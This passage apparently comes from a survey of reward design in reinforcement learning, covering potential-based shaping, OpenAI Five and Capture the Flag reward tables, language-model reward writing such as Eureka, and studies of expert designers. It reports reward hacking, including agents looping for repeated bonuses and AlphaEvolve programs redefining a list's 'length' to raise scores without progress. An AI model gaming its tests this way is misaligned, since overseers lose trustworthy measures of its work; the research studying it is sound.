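Many events also do not correspond to a change in potential. Each hit on a player may be worth something in itself, and no opposite event cancels it. Milestones are easier to convert into a potential. Klassen describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which an agent had to collect numbered flags in order. The state recorded how many flags the agent had collected, so the potential could rise with each one. But the potential has to return to zero at the end. If each flag adds 10 and the run ends with three flags, the agent loses 30 points on the last step. If the designer lets the agent keep those points, the method is no longer potential-based shaping.

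Researchers have tried to convert arbitrary bonuses automatically into ones that leave the optimal policy unchanged. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed such a method in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that it could still change that policy and proposed reducing the bonus during training until it disappears.

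Even a correct potential can make learning worse. The table shows Khabibullaev and Dandekar's results for the grid with lava, with ten runs for each kind of reward. The second column gives the success rate averaged over training.

| Extra reward | Average success | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 1 | 22.5% |
| Potential: straight-line distance | 0.45 | 3 | 53.3% |
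| Potential: shortest path around obstacles | 0.84 | 0 | 28.9% |
| Bonus for approach only | 0.00 | 10 | 7.7% |

The shortest-path potential helped because it led agents to the opening in the lava. The straight-line potential did not clearly change the success rate, but it more than doubled early deaths. Entering the lava ended the run and raised the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earned about 0.5 points, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over the whole run, dying earned no more extra reward than finishing, but agents early in training had not yet learned that. Agents with the approach-only bonus died least often, so a designer who looked only at deaths would have chosen that bonus, even though it was the only reward from which agents learned nothing useful.

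When agents on the grid with a wall could see only a 5 × 5 area, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task. All ten runs without extra reward learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one possible cause, the small reward that a negative potential gives for standing still. Reversing that reward did not solve the problem, and they don't know the cause.

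### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

OpenAI suggested that agents might avoid the boat's mistake by learning from human demonstrations or feedback instead of a hand-written score. But people's judgements can introduce a similar error, because people also value steps that lead to a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small error of this kind can do serious damage.

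Their example has three states. The agent earns nothing in the common state, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε. It then reaches an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step. It can stay there or move on to the goal, where it earns M points and returns to the common state. The run never ends, and the aim is to maximise the average reward per step.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1/100. An agent that always tries to move takes 102 steps per round on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Suppose a designer then gives the intermediate state a reward of M/20, which is 5 points, because it leads to the goal. Under the new reward, staying there earns 5 points per step, while going around earns 105 points in 102 steps. The best policy is now to stay in the intermediate state forever, which under the original reward averages −1 per step, the worst possible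 result.

If the other two rewards stay the same, the agent does best to stay in the intermediate state whenever that state's reward exceeds εM/(1 + ε). Here that threshold is 0.99 points, which is well below the actual reward of 5 and less than 1 per cent of the reward for the goal. If escaping from the common state took ten times as long, 0.1 points would be enough. Increasing M does not help if the designer always sets the intermediate reward at M/20, because both rewards grow together.

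The theorem concerns rewards that mix the true reward r with V, the value of a state. Here, value means how much more reward the agent can expect from that state onwards than it would earn at the average rate. Up to a change of scale and a constant, the designer's reward is

(1 − β)r + βV

where β is the share of value in the mixture. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the best policy under the mixture is the worst one under r, provided that M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β². For a share of 10 per cent, that means an ε below 1/30 and an M above 900, but these limits are stricter than necessary. With M at 100 and ε at 1/100, a share of just over 2 per cent is enough.

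V would be an excellent potential because, as Klassen points out, using the optimal value as the potential makes learning easy. Potential-based shaping rewards the agent for an increase in value and penalizes it for a decrease, so staying in a promising state brings almost no reward. But if V itself is the reward, the agent receives it again at every step it stays there.

The theorem applies only to the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the agent can reach the goal only rarely and can easily stay at, or return to, a step on the way. Both conditions hold in the boat race if finishing ends the run. Marklund and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. A reward function learned from human judgements gave points for reaching the top of the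 ladder, so the agent stayed there.

Marklund and colleagues trace this to how such reward functions are learned. A person comparing two short clips may prefer the one that leaves the agent in a better position, but the usual method assumes that the person is judging only what happened in the clips. If the two clips in each comparison show a single step from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the method learns V, up to a constant.

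### Comparing the repairs

A designer who can't express the bonus as a potential can use several simpler repairs. The results below are for the invented boat race with a 600-second limit.

| Repair | Effect on the loop | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cap target points at 1,000 | pays for 200 seconds, then stops | the boat can fill the cap in the lagoon and then finish, scoring the same 1,500 as a boat that races |
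| Pay for each target once | earns 30 points in total | a detour to collect those 30 points still pays |
| Charge 6 points a second | loses 1 point a second | the designer has to know how much the best loop earns |

A cap is easy to add and suits events such as damage, where the designer wants limited repetition. But the designer must also choose the cap's level, and once the agent reaches it, further events give no guidance.

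Rewarding each target only the first time the agent hits it removes the loop completely, but the agent needs to know which targets it has already hit. Otherwise the same action in what looks like the same situation is sometimes rewarded and sometimes not. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that one-time bonuses can still change which route is best, but considers bonuses at every step more dangerous because they can favour longer runs. A small reward for staying alive also rewards a repeatable event, although few designers would think of it that way.

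A time penalty works only within a certain range. At 6 points per second, a boat that goes straight to the finish scores 780, and one that loops for 480 seconds before finishing scores 300. At 13 points per second, going straight to the finish scores −60. If the boat could end the run immediately by sinking, it would score about zero, and sinking would become the best policy.

The most direct fix is a symmetric penalty, which subtracts as many points for moving back as the agent earned for moving forward. Without discounting, this is potential-based shaping, apart from the rule about the end of the run. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) notes that people sometimes leave out the discount factor when they use potentials. The resulting error can be small. With a discount factor of 0.99, going back and forth forever between two squares in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid is worth about 2.0 points under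 the approach-only bonus, but only about 0.06 with a symmetric penalty and no discount factor in the bonus.

A penalty on a repeated event, like the zombie study's penalty for restarting a chase, has to be at least as large as the reward it is meant to cancel. Parr describes a robot footballer that earns a reward for getting the ball and learns to "vibrate", touching it continually without trying to score. If each touch earns 2 points and losing the ball costs 1, every repetition still earns a net point.

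## Dota 2 and Capture the Flag: event weights set by hand and by evolution

Two game-playing systems learned mostly from points for repeatable events and went on to beat strong human players. For OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, the designers set the event weights by hand. DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents started with random event weights, and an evolutionary process adjusted them during training. Both games have winners and losers, so the researchers could judge the weights by whether the agents won, not just by the weighted score.

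### OpenAI Five's reward table

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight over a map. Heroes grow stronger by collecting gold and experience, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the opposing base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how OpenAI Five trained for ten months against current and earlier versions of itself. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public, including 3,140 that the humans abandoned.

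A game takes about 45 minutes and 20,000 decisions, so the final result gives little information about which decisions helped. The designers therefore also rewarded events that human players generally consider good and penalised those they consider bad. These are the main entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
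| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | one hero |
| Gaining 100 experience | 0.2 | one hero |
| Recovering from no health to full health | 2 | one hero |
| Dying | −1 | one hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | one hero |
| Striking the final blow on a minor creature | −0.16 | one hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | one hero |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty because the kill also brings gold and experience, which earn points of their own, and the designers thought the total was too high. Likewise, the final blow on a minor creature would earn about 0.56 points without its penalty, and earns about 0.4 with it. When one event sets off others, its own weight may differ in sign from its total effect on the score.

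Some of the measures are nonlinear, like those in the zombie study. The first quarter of a hero's health, from 0 to 25%, is worth 0.93 points and the last quarter only 0.25, so healing earns more when a hero is nearly dead than when it is nearly at full health. The designers set this curve once and never tuned it.

Berner and colleagues describe their scheme as loosely modelled on potential-based shaping, without its guarantees. Unlike in potential-based shaping, a hero keeps the points for gaining gold even after spending or losing it.

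The team chose the weights at the start of the project, using members' knowledge of the game. They made small changes when new versions of Dota 2 came out, but found their first choice of what to reward worked fairly well. They did not search systematically for better weights, and they considered even four full-scale training runs too expensive.

The designers added the lane penalty later, because the agents tended to stay together in one of the map's three lanes, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other two. They began assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalising them for leaving. At the listed weights, a hero that spent 33 seconds in the wrong lane lost about as much reward as a win earned. A later experiment without the lane assignments suggested that they had helped little.

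### Opponents, game time and teammates

The designers adjusted these rewards in three ways before the agents learned from them. First, they subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward. If one hero gains 100 gold, it earns 0.6 points and each of its five opponents loses 0.12. If all ten heroes gain 100 gold, no hero earns any points. Two teams therefore can't both earn points by collecting gold and avoiding a fight, although a team that collects gold faster than its opponents still can.

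Second, they multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. Heroes become much more powerful during a game, so without this scaling most of the reward would come near the end and the agents would learn little about the opening. The scaling also makes buildings worth less relative to a win as the game goes on. A barracks is worth 6 points at the start, 3.6 after 10 minutes and 1.3 after 30, while a win is always worth 5.

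Third, they shared rewards within the team using a parameter called team spirit, written τ:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the reward hero i earned and ρ̄ is the team's average. Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing. With τ at 0, that hero keeps the whole point. With τ at 0.5, it gets 0.6 and each teammate gets 0.1. With τ at 1, all five get 0.2.

The designers ultimately wanted a τ of 1, because the team wins or loses together. But sharing rewards also credits heroes for things they had no part in, which makes it harder to learn from the result. In short experiments, a τ of 0 worked best at the start of training and 0.5 worked best somewhat later. The best reward for learning therefore changed as the agents improved, and at both stages it differed from the reward that described the goal most accurately.

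### Training on winning alone

Berner and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that rewarded agents only for the result of the game. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating based on wins and losses. A random player scores 0, and a player rated 8.3 points above an opponent wins about 80 per cent of their games. The win-only agents reached 155, well above the score of about 100 for a hand-written program that could beat beginners. They needed far more games than agents with the full reward table, and seemed weaker at the beginning of a game than at the end. The version that beat the world champions was rated 254, but it also trained on a much larger scale.

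The win-only agents also discounted future rewards much less, with a horizon of one hour instead of 180 seconds. With the shorter horizon, a win ten minutes away is worth only about 0.18 points, as much as a hero ten minutes into a game would earn by picking up 50 gold immediately. Event rewards therefore had to guide most of the shorter-horizon agents' decisions, even though winning had one of the largest weights. Extending a skilled agent's horizon to 6–12 minutes raised its win rate.

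The team found by accident that the win rate could still rise without a matching rise in event reward. While investigating a failed change to the network, a team member set 128 of its parameters to zero, and the new version won about 55 per cent of games against the old one. The researchers noticed this because they were also measuring wins. The event reward was about the same as before, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had not found the improvement.

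### Capture the Flag: two levels of learning

In Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena, players try to take the opposing team's flag and carry it to their own base. "Tagging" an opponent with a shot sends them back to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents together on maps that changed from match to match (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018).

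The game recognises 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Each agent had its own table of weights for these events, and training worked on two levels:

- **Inner level:** reinforcement learning changes the agent's policy to maximise the discounted sum of its own weighted rewards.
- **Outer level:** population-based training changes the weights, along with settings such as the learning rate, to maximise the probability that the agent's team wins.

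The outer level periodically compares two agents by estimating, from past matches, how often two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. If that estimate reaches 70 per cent for either agent, the weaker one copies the stronger one's network, weights and settings. Each copied weight then has a 5 per cent chance of moving up or down by 20 per cent. The agent plays 1,000 games before it can change again, to give it time to learn from the new weights.

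Each agent played about 450,000 games, which allows at most 450 rounds of copying and an average of about 22 changes to each weight. Four increases of 20 per cent are enough to double a weight, but no number of 20 per cent changes can reverse its sign. The designers had chosen the events and decided which were good or bad, so evolution set only the sizes of the weights.

### What the evolved weights added

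The researchers compared the evolved weights with Quake's standard points:

| Event | Standard points |
|---|---|
| Capturing the flag | 6 |
| A teammate capturing the flag | 5 |
| Tagging an opponent who has the flag | 2 |
| Picking up the flag, returning it, or tagging another opponent | 1 each |
| The seven other events, including an opponent's capture | 0 |

The standard points don't penalise a team when its opponents capture the flag. A team that loses 5–6 therefore earns more from captures than one that wins 4–0. The points for returning flags and tagging carriers still give teams some reason to defend.

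The evolved weights changed during training. The weight for picking up the opposing flag was large early on and later fell. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent's capture both doubled, and the agents spent more time defending their base. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) reports a similar change in simulated football, where population-based training shifted the weights from frequent individual rewards towards the result of the game, while the players progressed from chasing the ball to cooperating.

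The full Capture the Flag agents reached an Elo rating of 1,600, compared with 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones, according to Synced (2019). The study's version of Elo adds teammates' ratings together, so two such agents should beat two strong humans about 97 per cent of the time. These agents also had a network that worked at two speeds, so their success doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

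A navigation test separates the contributions better. Pairs of agents collected flags with no opponents on the map, a task they had not trained on:

| Training | Weights | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| One agent playing itself | standard points | 9 |
| Population of 30 | standard points | 14 |
| Population of 30 | evolved | 23 |
| Population of 30, two-speed network | evolved | 37 |

The second and third rows differ only in their weights, so evolving the weights added nine flags. This test measures navigation and cooperation rather than winning. None of the comparisons included new agents trained from the beginning on the final evolved weights, so it is unclear whether the agents benefited more from better weights or from weights that changed as they learned.

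Agents rewarded only for the result of the match learned nothing. Discounting may explain much of this. The agents acted 15 times a second, and a reward lost 1 per cent of its value with each step of delay. If the win-only agents used the same discount, a win one minute away was worth about 0.01 per cent of its full value. With OpenAI's one-hour horizon, it would have kept 98 per cent. The failure is therefore weak evidence that agents can't learn from winning alone. The discount also suggests why the event weights mattered so much. Carrying a flag home takes many seconds, so an agent that discounts this steeply needs an immediate reward for picking it up.

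### When the outer test is missing or is itself a proxy

Population-based training corrects weights automatically, but it has to train many agents at once. OpenAI's approach needed only one agent, but relied on the designers to guess good initial weights and watch the win rate. Both approaches depended on a test outside the weighted sum. *The pursuit of happiness* explains this general idea as the optimal reward framework. The designer has an objective reward, which defines the task, and gives the agent a subjective reward, which may be easier to learn from. The best subjective reward is the one that leads the agent to do best on the objective reward.

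Winning is an unusually good objective reward, but whether an agent wins in training depends on its opponents. The Capture the Flag agents evolved to beat one another. Two professional game testers later looked for weaknesses that this training had not exposed. After six hours on one map, the testers could win consistently by studying the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25 per cent of the time.

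Many tasks have no winner to serve as the outer test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control* also trains a policy on one level and adjusts its reward on another, but it keeps the learned reward close to a hand-written one. This limits the harm from a poor outer test but tends to preserve mistakes in the hand-written reward. Designers can instead fit the weights to people's preferences between behaviours, which makes those preferences the outer test.

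### Eureka: a language model writes the reward

A language model can propose the measures as well as the weights, but something still has to choose between its proposals. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's code, leaving out any existing reward. The system works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as code.
2. The system trains an agent on each one that runs, then scores the agent with a fitness function F that people have supplied.
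3. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, its score, and a record of how each component changed during training.
4. It writes 16 revised versions, and the process repeats for five rounds.

Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The researchers used training settings tuned for the human rewards, which should have favoured the humans. But Eureka could select the best of 80 reward functions in each run, using the same F that was used for the comparison.

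The record of the components helps GPT-4 identify why a reward works. When the researchers gave it only F, the average normalised score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. Starting from a human reward also improved the results, even when that reward was poor. Ma, Liang and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward.

One of Eureka's published examples, for turning an object in a robot hand, ends with this sum:

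reward = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × angular velocity penalty

The last term penalizes spinning the object faster than the limit of 0.5, but the penalty is largest just above that limit and shrinks at higher speeds. It subtracts about 0.12 points at a speed of 0.6 and only 0.001 at 1.5. A designer reading the names and weights would probably miss this. The search could still keep such a reward if it produced good results under F, and nothing would prompt a correction to the term.

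F can also be wrong. The researchers trained one simulated humanoid to run using Eureka's best reward under F, and another using a person's written feedback. They showed videos of both to 20 people, and a large majority preferred the second, which ran a little slower but had a safer, more stable gait. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls it a serious limitation that Eureka can refine a reward but cannot define good performance by itself.

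### Newer systems and their failures

Some later systems use language models mainly to adjust weights. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), a language model received a racing agent's results after each round of training and proposed new weights. The rate at which the car left the road fell from 83.2 to 14.8 per cent, while its average speed rose from 121.3 to 135.2 km/h. A human expert with the same information made more erratic progress. Because both measures improved, the new weights could be judged without deciding how much extra speed would justify leaving the road more often.

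*ERFSL* (2026) separates writing the reward components from setting their weights. A language model writes one component for each of the user's requirements, and the system tests each component by itself. The model then starts with five sets of weights that put the components on a similar scale, and adjusts them using summaries of the training logs. Separating the two steps makes it easier to tell a faulty component from a badly chosen weight.

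Other systems change how the search tests its candidates. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, screens them with simple rules and then with small models before it trains full policies. This saves computing time, but the search can discard a good reward that does badly on an early test. *RDA* (2026) adds a check on the agent's behaviour by examining images of what it did and looking for the point where it failed. Its version of Eureka, updated to use GPT-5, receives only the mean, minimum and maximum of each reward component.

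Language models also make recurring mistakes in the reward code. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* identifies "reward flooding", misinterpretations of the simulator's variables or functions, and, more rarely, added rewards that give too little guidance. An outer test can reject many such rewards if the agent can't exploit the test too.

That condition often fails in AlphaEvolve, Google's program-search system. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians using the system, found that programs frequently raised their scores without making useful progress. In one case, a program created a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant. An AI critic checked each scoring function for common loopholes before the search began and caught many, but new ones still appeared regularly. A program that can redefine the quantities in its own test has many more ways to score well than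 a Dota 2 agent, which can affect the result only through moves the game allows. A better search is more likely to find those ways.

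## Expert designers choosing weights in a small grid world

Dota 2 is too large for anyone to work out the best policy under a given set of weights. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched designers work on a task small enough for a computer to solve exactly. The designers had only four numbers to choose and knew the true objective, but 16 of the 30 experts wrote a reward whose best policy did not always perform the task.

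### Four numbers for a hungry agent

The Hungry Thirsty task takes place on a grid of 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 cells, with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. A run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and eating removes hunger for just one step. It can drink only at the water. After a drink, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

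The true metric is the number of steps on which the agent is fed, meaning not hungry. The best policy is to eat until thirst returns, walk to the water, drink and walk back. The designer sets one reward for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Fed | c | d |

At every step the agent is in exactly one of these four conditions. Without discounting, the score of a run is therefore a weighted sum of four counts:

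score = a × (hungry, thirsty steps) + b × (hungry, not thirsty steps) + c × (fed, thirsty steps) + d × (fed, not thirsty steps)

Booth and colleagues write such a reward as [a, b, c, d], so the true metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. The counts always total 200, so adding the same amount to all four numbers raises every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] gives the same ranking as the true metric.

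### Why staying at the water can pay

A designer might reasonably give an agent a small reward for being hungry but not thirsty, since it is then ready to eat. But the agent can keep collecting that reward indefinitely by standing at the water and drinking.

The table gives the average number of steps in a round trip from one drink to the next, for an agent that turns back as soon as it gets thirsty. The distances are the shortest and longest between food and water on the 4 × 4 grid.

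| Steps spent | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Fed | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Whole trip | 13.7 | 17.1 |

Suppose each fed step earns 1, each step spent both hungry and thirsty earns 0, and b is 0.5. With the food nine steps away, a round trip earns 3.9 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 7.1 points in 17.1 steps, or 0.42 per step. Staying at the water earns 0.5 per step if constant drinking prevents thirst. Over 200 steps, the agent that never eats scores 100 and the one that does the task scores about 83.

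Staying at the water becomes the better choice when b exceeds 0.37 at a distance of nine steps, or 0.71 at a distance of three. A designer who tests b = 0.5 on an easy three-step layout will therefore miss the problem that appears at nine steps.

A penalty for being hungry and thirsty makes the problem worse, because the agent is in that condition on most of its walks back to the water. With the reward [−1, 0, 1, 1] and food nine steps away, the agent loses an average of 0.17 points per step on a round trip. Staying at the water earns zero, so it is the best policy.

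One expert, P23, submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. Booth and colleagues found that this reward produced the right policy when food and water were in adjacent corners, but not when they were as far apart as possible. This matches the arithmetic above. Round trips earn 0.62 per step at a distance of three and 0.39 at nine, compared with 0.5 for staying at the water.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

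A reward can make the right policy the best one and still be hard to learn from, and how hard may depend on the learning algorithm. To test this, Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 combinations of the four numbers, leaving out some that obviously favoured staying at the water. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each combination for 2,000 runs and counted the steps agents spent fed over all of training, so a reward did well only if agents learned the task quickly. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets how much each new experience shifts the agent's estimates.

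They also trained four algorithms, Q-learning and three neural-network methods (DDQN, PPO and A2C), on 107 rewards that the experts had written. The table shows how well the rankings of the rewards agreed, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order.

| Change | Rewards compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
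| Discount factor 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm (six pairs) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

With a correlation of 0.07, a reward that beats another at one discount factor has only about a 54 per cent chance of beating it at the other, ignoring ties. Some of the disagreement is presumably noise, since each average came from only ten agents. But Booth and colleagues retrained agents 1,000 times on the rewards with the largest differences, and the differences remained. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged 6 fed steps per run at a discount factor of 0.99 and 47 at 0.8.

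The algorithm made a similar difference. With the weights [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], DDQN agents averaged 46 fed steps per run and A2C agents almost none. The gap was smaller but still clear in a repeat with 30 agents each, where DDQN averaged 28 and A2C averaged 3.

Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data too closely. A reward is overfitted if it beats an alternative under the settings the designer tried but does worse across a wider range of settings. Overfitting can also make comparisons between algorithms unfair. If researchers tuned the reward for their own algorithm, a rival may do badly because the reward doesn't suit it.

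The true metric worked fairly well as a reward. In its other form, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], it was the best reward at a discount factor of 0.99. When Booth and colleagues retrained agents on it 1,000 times at a discount factor of 0.8, the agents got 54 fed steps per run, compared with 44 for the reward that had originally come first. At 0.5 it did about as well as the original winner. It did worse at the higher learning rate, with 27 fed steps against 38. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was [0, 0, 1, 1].

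### What the experts did

The 30 experts came from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had used or studied reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and to train at least three agents. They could watch the agents and see a graph of the true metric. Booth and colleagues paid a bonus to the designers of the ten best agents. After the first 12 experts struggled on the 6 × 6 grid, the researchers switched to the 4 × 4 grid for the rest.

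Any of the available algorithms could learn from the true metric, but 97 per cent of the experts added rewards or penalties of their own. They tried about four different reward functions each. To check the final choices, the researchers computed the best policy for each one and compared the number of steps the agent spent fed with the number under the best policy for the true metric. In the easiest layouts, 25 of the 30 reward functions passed, but only 14 passed when food and water were furthest apart. The other 16 (53 per cent) therefore failed to describe the task in at least some layouts.

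The researchers tested for overfitting among the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts. They retrained agents on each expert's rewards using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22 (68 per cent), a reward the expert had discarded beat the submitted one by at least four fed steps per run with at least one of these algorithms. This definition of overfitting is generous, because one algorithm is enough. When the researchers averaged over all three, 11 of 24 experts (46 per cent) had overfitted.

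P20, for example, discarded [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave 28 fed steps per run with DDQN, and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 0.2. Dividing the second reward by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which has similar proportions to the first, so the size of the numbers was probably a large part of the problem. Multiplying every weight by 100 does not change which policy is best, but it changes how strongly each reward affects a neural network during training.

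### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

The experts talked aloud as they worked, and their comments help explain the mistakes. Most (83 per cent) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave each a number to match. P25 reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. Under the resulting reward, [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], the best policy was to drink forever.

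P25's ranking is sensible for single moments, but the algorithm adds up the rewards over the whole run, so the number of steps an agent can spend in a condition matters as much as the reward for each step. Only 30 per cent of the experts mentioned this. One of them, P23, explained that an agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", but still submitted a reward of 0.5 for that condition.

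This error is to reward a means as if it were an end. A potential-based reward for quenching thirst would avoid it, but the four numbers in this study could not express one. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the task and another, treated as a setting of the algorithm, to help it learn. They studied only one small task, and unlike many real tasks, it had a known true metric.

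Trial and error is common outside the laboratory too. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year, and 22 had used trial and error to refine their most recent one. Eighteen judged rewards by watching trained agents, and only two by scoring example runs. Seven had caught an agent exploiting a loophole. Knox and colleagues also found trial-and-error reward design in research on autonomous driving.

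Systems such as Eureka use a language model to do the trial and error. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares six of these systems, the gains shrink in later rounds, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and the model mainly adjusts the coefficients. Policies could also score highly while behaving strangely. Nine policies for a simulated humanoid earned at least 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but two of the researchers judged all nine unnatural. A hand-written policy earned a similar reward by hopping while facing backwards.

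### Checking a reward against ranked runs

A designer can test a reward before training by checking whether it ranks example runs as a person would. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure this with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, where a trajectory is the record of a run:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P counts the pairs of runs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q counts the pairs they rank in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y counts those that tie only in the person's ranking. Without ties, the coefficient equals the alignment score from the Gran Turismo work described earlier.

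The table applies P23's reward to four invented runs, ignoring discounting.

| Run | Hungry, thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed, thirsty | Fed, not thirsty | Total fed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats often | 40 | 60 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 123 |
| Eats sometimes | 80 | 75 | 5 | 40 | 45 | 76 |
| Wanders about | 185 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Stays at the water | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

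A person who cares about fed steps would rank the runs in the order shown. The reward gives the same order for four of the six pairs, but it ranks staying at the water above both eating sometimes and wandering about. The coefficient is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33, so the designer can spot the problem without any training. Without the run that stays at the water, the coefficient would have been a perfect 1. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend choosing runs that differ as much as possible, for example by taking them from agents partly trained on different rewards.

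They also prove that potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient as long as the compared runs have the same distribution of starting states, so a designer can add this kind of shaping reward without lowering the coefficient.

Eleven practitioners tested the coefficient on Hungry Thirsty. In each round they saw two reward functions and a ranking of 12 runs, and had to choose the reward function that would train better agents. They chose correctly 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient, 93 per cent with it, and 95 per cent when a graph of the disagreements was added. They also reported less mental effort. However, the "expert" ranking came from the true metric, so the study shows that people can use an accurate coefficient but doesn't show whether rankings made by people would produce one.

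The pairs included [−5, 0, 3.25, 5] and [−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5], which differ only in the reward for being hungry but not thirsty. Agents trained on the first averaged 32 fed steps per run at the end of training, and agents trained on the second averaged 1.2.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which 11 practitioners chose eight weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, a task where a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. All the participants could see how their weights scored the clips, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' final weights landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five, though with so few people the size of this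 difference is very uncertain. The coefficient saved little work, since participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

### Letting the preferences set the weights

Instead of adjusting weights by hand, a designer can have a computer find the weights that best match the preferences. The coefficient itself is awkward to optimise because it changes in jumps, when a pair switches order. Muslimani and colleagues replace it with a smooth version, Soft-TAC, which averages this quantity over all the pairs:

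y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the scores of the two runs, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a larger α makes the rise steeper. Weights learned this way from the 148 Lunar Lander preferences led to a success rate of 70 per cent, about the same as the rate for weights people chose with the coefficient's help. With the task's standard reward, the success rate was 100 per cent.

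Because tanh levels off, a pair that the reward badly misranks has little further influence on the weights. Under cross-entropy, the usual method, such a pair keeps influencing them. In Gran Turismo 7, the researchers used each method to learn the weight for progress along the track from 1,429 pairs of drives, labelled by lap time. Agents trained with the cross-entropy weight of 0.5 averaged 277.7 seconds per lap, compared with 270.7 seconds for the Soft-TAC weight of 7.0 and 276.0 seconds for the standard reward's weight of 1.0.

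### Choosing measures and asking questions

Both methods start with a fixed list of measures and a fixed set of runs. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) starts earlier, with a description of the task in ordinary language. The designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. For example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, which the designer can measure by how long the trip takes.

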